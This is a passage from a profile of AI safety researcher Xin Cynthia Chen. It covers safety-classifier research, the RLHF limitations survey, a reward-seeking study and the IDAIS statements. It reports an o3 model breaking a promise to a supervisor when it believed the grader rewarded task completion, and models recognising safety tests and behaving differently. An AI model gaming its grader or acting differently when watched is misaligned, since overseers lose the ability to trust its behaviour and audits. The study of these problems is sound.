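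*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) compared flat facets with cones and cylinders on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. A cone marks as unsafe everything within a certain angle of a central direction, and when that angle is 90 degrees, the cone becomes a flat facet. The paper's reference list wrongly credits SaP to a "Zijian Chen".

With 36 constraints of each shape and about 29,000 test examples, labelling accuracy was 95.6% for cones, 95.0% for cylinders and 94.0% for flat facets. Cones did best in nine of the 14 harm categories and flat facets in none. However, the comparison did not isolate the effect of shape. The flat facets had weights of very different sizes, which Uehara and colleagues blame for their lower score, while the other two shapes corrected for this. Nine of the 36 cones also opened to the full 90 degrees, which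 made them flat.

Their finding on the number of facets is probably more useful. They replaced SaP's encoder with a sparse autoencoder, which must also rebuild the original representation from its features. When they used a separate classifier for each kind of harm, two facets worked best in 12 of 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B. On the older Qwen2-1.5B, using so few facets sometimes lowered accuracy, for example from 93.1% to 83.3% on child abuse.

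Uehara and colleagues did not test steering, adversarial prompts or the effect of cones on general knowledge. SaP steered better than a more accurate classifier, so the cones' 1.6-point lead is weak evidence that they would make a better defence.

They ran a small moderation test with flat facets on Qwen2-1.5B, using 482 prompts. The share of harmful requests blocked rose only from 82.4% to 84.1%, while the share of harmless requests allowed fell from 96.5% to 89.3%. Flat facets may add little against ordinary harmful requests, at least when the system uses them to block instead of steer.

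## What has she publicly said or signed about AI risk?

Chen has said very little about AI risk in her own words. Her name is on a 32-author survey of the flaws in RLHF and on three joint statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists meet. The statements go much further than anything she has written alone or with a few colleagues.

### Her own words

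The fullest account of her aims is still a 2022 biography, published by both the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, which describes her interest in alignment where mistakes are "costly" and human guidance is scarce. It is written in the third person and predates her doctorate. It doesn't mention catastrophe or extinction, and a "costly" mistake could be anything from a car crash to something far worse.

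Chen's 2022 forum post for fellowship applicants used FLI's definition of existential risk, so it reveals little about her own view. In their 2025 paper on the Safety Polytope, she and her colleagues wrote that language models "pose significant safety risks through harmful outputs and vulnerability to adversarial attacks". This statement about danger is fairly direct, but it concerns the misuse of current chatbots.

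No talk or interview in which she discusses AI risk has turned up. With such a common name, one would be easy to miss.

### The RLHF survey

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the weaknesses of what was then the main method for turning a language model into a helpful chatbot. The survey covers more than 250 papers, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, the forum post that introduced it. Chen is the 25th listed author. The Future of Life Institute credits the survey to its fellows Casper, Anwar and Cynthia Chen, which confirms that the paper's "Xin Chen, ETH Zurich" is her.

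RLHF starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. It then has three steps:

1. **Feedback.** The model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. This happens many thousands of times.
2. **Reward model.** A second network learns to give each answer a score, *r*, so that the answers people preferred score higher.
3. **Policy.** Reinforcement learning adjusts the original model to write answers that score highly.

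In the usual version of step 2, the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance. Step 3 then maximises

E[ r(answer) ] − β × D

where D measures how far the new policy has moved from the original model, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against it. Without this penalty, the policy can drift into strange text that happens to score well.

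Suppose the evaluators can't check the facts, and 73% of the time they choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one. The reward model learns to score the confident answer a full point higher, and step 3 trains the policy to write more answers like it. The model becomes less truthful even though no step malfunctioned.

Casper and colleagues called a problem "tractable" if a better version of RLHF could solve it, and "fundamental" if a full solution would need a method that is no longer RLHF. They acknowledged that the distinction isn't sharp, since careless mistakes by evaluators count as tractable even though nobody can eliminate them entirely. The table gives one problem of each kind for each step.

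| Step | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Evaluators make careless mistakes | People judge difficult work badly |
| Reward model | Testing a reward model is expensive | One reward cannot represent people who disagree |
| Policy | Answers lose their variety | A policy can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards |

For the first fundamental problem, they cited an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. More careful evaluators would help, but people are likely to miss more errors as models take on work that few people can check.

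The second problem would remain even if every evaluator were perfectly careful. In three earlier studies, evaluators agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, the reward model gives A the higher score, and a policy that maximises the score gives A to everyone, even though the data accurately recorded the minority's preference.

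The third is about what the policy learns. Lauro Langosco, one of the survey's authors, had earlier studied an agent trained on CoinRun, a game that Chen also used in her imitation study. Although the rewards were correct throughout, the agent learned to run right because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it. The survey also lists a tendency for reinforcement-learning agents to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. This is probably the survey's closest link to existential risk.

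Their technical proposals included AI tools that help evaluators find errors, feedback on specific passages instead of whole answers, and reward models that estimate their uncertainty. They also argued that developers should not rely on RLHF alone, and should publish how they chose evaluators, what feedback they collected, the results of audits, and how they planned to catch failures after release. Three months later, Chen signed a statement asking governments to make audits compulsory.

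### Evidence from a newer model

Later work gives some support to the concern raised in the survey about what policies learn. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model follows its developers' wishes or its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't separate the two, because a grader usually rewards what the developers want.

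The team therefore trained two copies of OpenAI's o3 model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

A version from late in o3's training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version also broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents' main effect was to make it more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

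This is not a direct test of RLHF, because the training run used automated graders and no safety training. The trend also appeared on only some of the tasks. But replacing people with automated graders evidently doesn't remove the problem. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly guesses what its grader will reward gets full reward, so training can't penalise it for guessing. They add that some training methods can partly reduce the harm. This fits the survey's description of a fundamental problem as one that developers can ease but not fully solve within RLHF.

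### The statements from the dialogues

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first IDAIS meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded and where Chen had interned, was a partner in the meeting. That connection may explain how she came to take part, though there is no direct evidence.

The signatory lists describe Xin Chen only as a PhD student at ETH Zurich. This is very probably Xin Cynthia Chen, given her ties to Russell's centre and to FLI, whose president, Max Tegmark, also signed at Oxford. The Shanghai list gives her name as 陈欣, the best evidence so far of how she writes it in Chinese.

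| Meeting | Chen's signature | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Yes | Registration, audits, red lines, more safety research |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Not listed | Bans on AI that copies itself, seeks power or deceives its creators |
| Venice, September 2024 | Yes | Emergency plans, safety cases, verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yes, according to a copy of the IDAIS site | Safety evaluations, verifiable red lines, safe design |
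| London, April 2026 | Unconfirmed | Defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Oxford text has the strongest language on existential risk. Its 19 signatories wrote that "AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They wanted governments to require registration of every model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of frontier developers' information security and model safety. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. They also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

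At Venice the proposals became more detailed. The full text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), has three parts:

- **Emergency preparedness.** National safety authorities would agree on model registration, incident reporting and contingency plans, coordinated by an international body.
- **Safety assurance.** Developers of the most capable models would need a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe.
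- **Verification.** Governments and philanthropists would fund research into ways of checking developers' safety claims, and perhaps later those of other states.

The Venice signatories considered testing alone too coarse to guarantee the safety of advanced systems. By that standard, the Safety Polytope's results against adversarial prompts would be only a small part of a safety case. The signatories also wanted developers to show that their systems would not cross red lines such as those agreed in Beijing. Chen is not listed as a signatory of the March 2024 Beijing statement, but she signed the Venice statement, which builds on it, so her absence from the earlier list is poor evidence that she disagreed.

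The Shanghai statement was about deception and loss of control. Its signatories wrote that some AI systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. They called for safety evaluations before release, monitoring before and after release, red lines that other countries could verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start.

The evidence for Chen's Shanghai signature is a copy of the IDAIS website on an unrelated domain. No original page has turned up. Another online directory of signatories lists her as signing only at Oxford and Venice, but it also leaves out Geoffrey Hinton's Shanghai signature, so it is probably out of date.

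It is unclear whether she signed the London Declaration. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four founders but doesn't mention her. The signatories warned that people with very few resources could gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

### How much weight her signatures can bear

Chen signed three statements in 21 months, which is better evidence of her views than a single signature would be. She probably broadly agrees that advanced AI could escape human control with catastrophic results and that developers need outside checks, since both ideas appear in all three statements.

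Her views on the details are much less clear. People sign a consensus statement as a whole, so she may have strongly supported the one-third spending target or merely accepted it. The phrase "may pose an existential risk" also doesn't specify a probability, so someone who thought the chance was 1% could sign it as readily as someone who thought it was 50%.

She was the only person listed as a PhD student on each of the three lists. That shows unusual access for someone at her career stage, but not how much of the text she wrote. She is also said to help organise the dialogues, though this is unconfirmed. Her name appears next to those of people from the organising groups on the Oxford and Venice lists, which would be consistent with that claim. However, she is among the researchers on the Shanghai list, and no published account describes her as an organiser.

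### Objections to the demands

According to SciTechDaily's *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control*, Russell called companies' usual objection that regulation stifles innovation ridiculous, and said sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies do. He was defending a 2024 paper in *Science* that he wrote with several other IDAIS signatories, but not with Chen. His reply is a good point about how little regulation there was, but it doesn't address what registration or audits would cost a small developer.

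The Elders' *各国政府必须立即采取行动，为公共利益管理人工智能* (2026), a declaration by AI experts, Nobel laureates and former heads of state, rejects other critics' arguments that AI changes too fast to regulate, that companies will regulate themselves, and that competition between countries matters more than public safety. Its signatories replied that the public expects governments to stop companies from sacrificing safety for profit. The Venice statement addresses the worry about competition more practically. It proposes treating safety research as a separate area of cooperation and developing ways to check that other countries keep their promises, though those methods still needed a lot of research in 2024.

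Some of the Oxford demands would also be hard to carry out. Once a developer has released an open-source model, anyone can copy it, and a government would struggle to register or shut down every copy. Whether a company meets the one-third spending target depends on what counts as safety research. RLHF makes chatbots safer and easier to sell, so a company could get much closer to the target by counting it.

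Audits face a technical problem that has become more serious since 2023. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that models are learning to tell safety tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. Højmark and colleagues selected an example in which GPT-5.5 recognised a conflict between a user and a grader as a test and sided with the user. A model that recognises tests could pass an audit and behave differently afterwards. The Venice demands for monitoring after release and for access to a developer's staff and records would help, because auditors would not have to rely only on the model's behaviour in tests.

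At Oxford, the signatories asked governments to require audits. The London signatories wanted a legal compact for testing models with advanced cyberattack abilities before release, not just voluntary commitments, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The Venice statement describes companies' existing safety policies as part of a "patchwork of voluntary commitments". It goes further than the other two, suggesting that governments could stop a company from training or deploying its most capable models until independent experts had approved the safety case.
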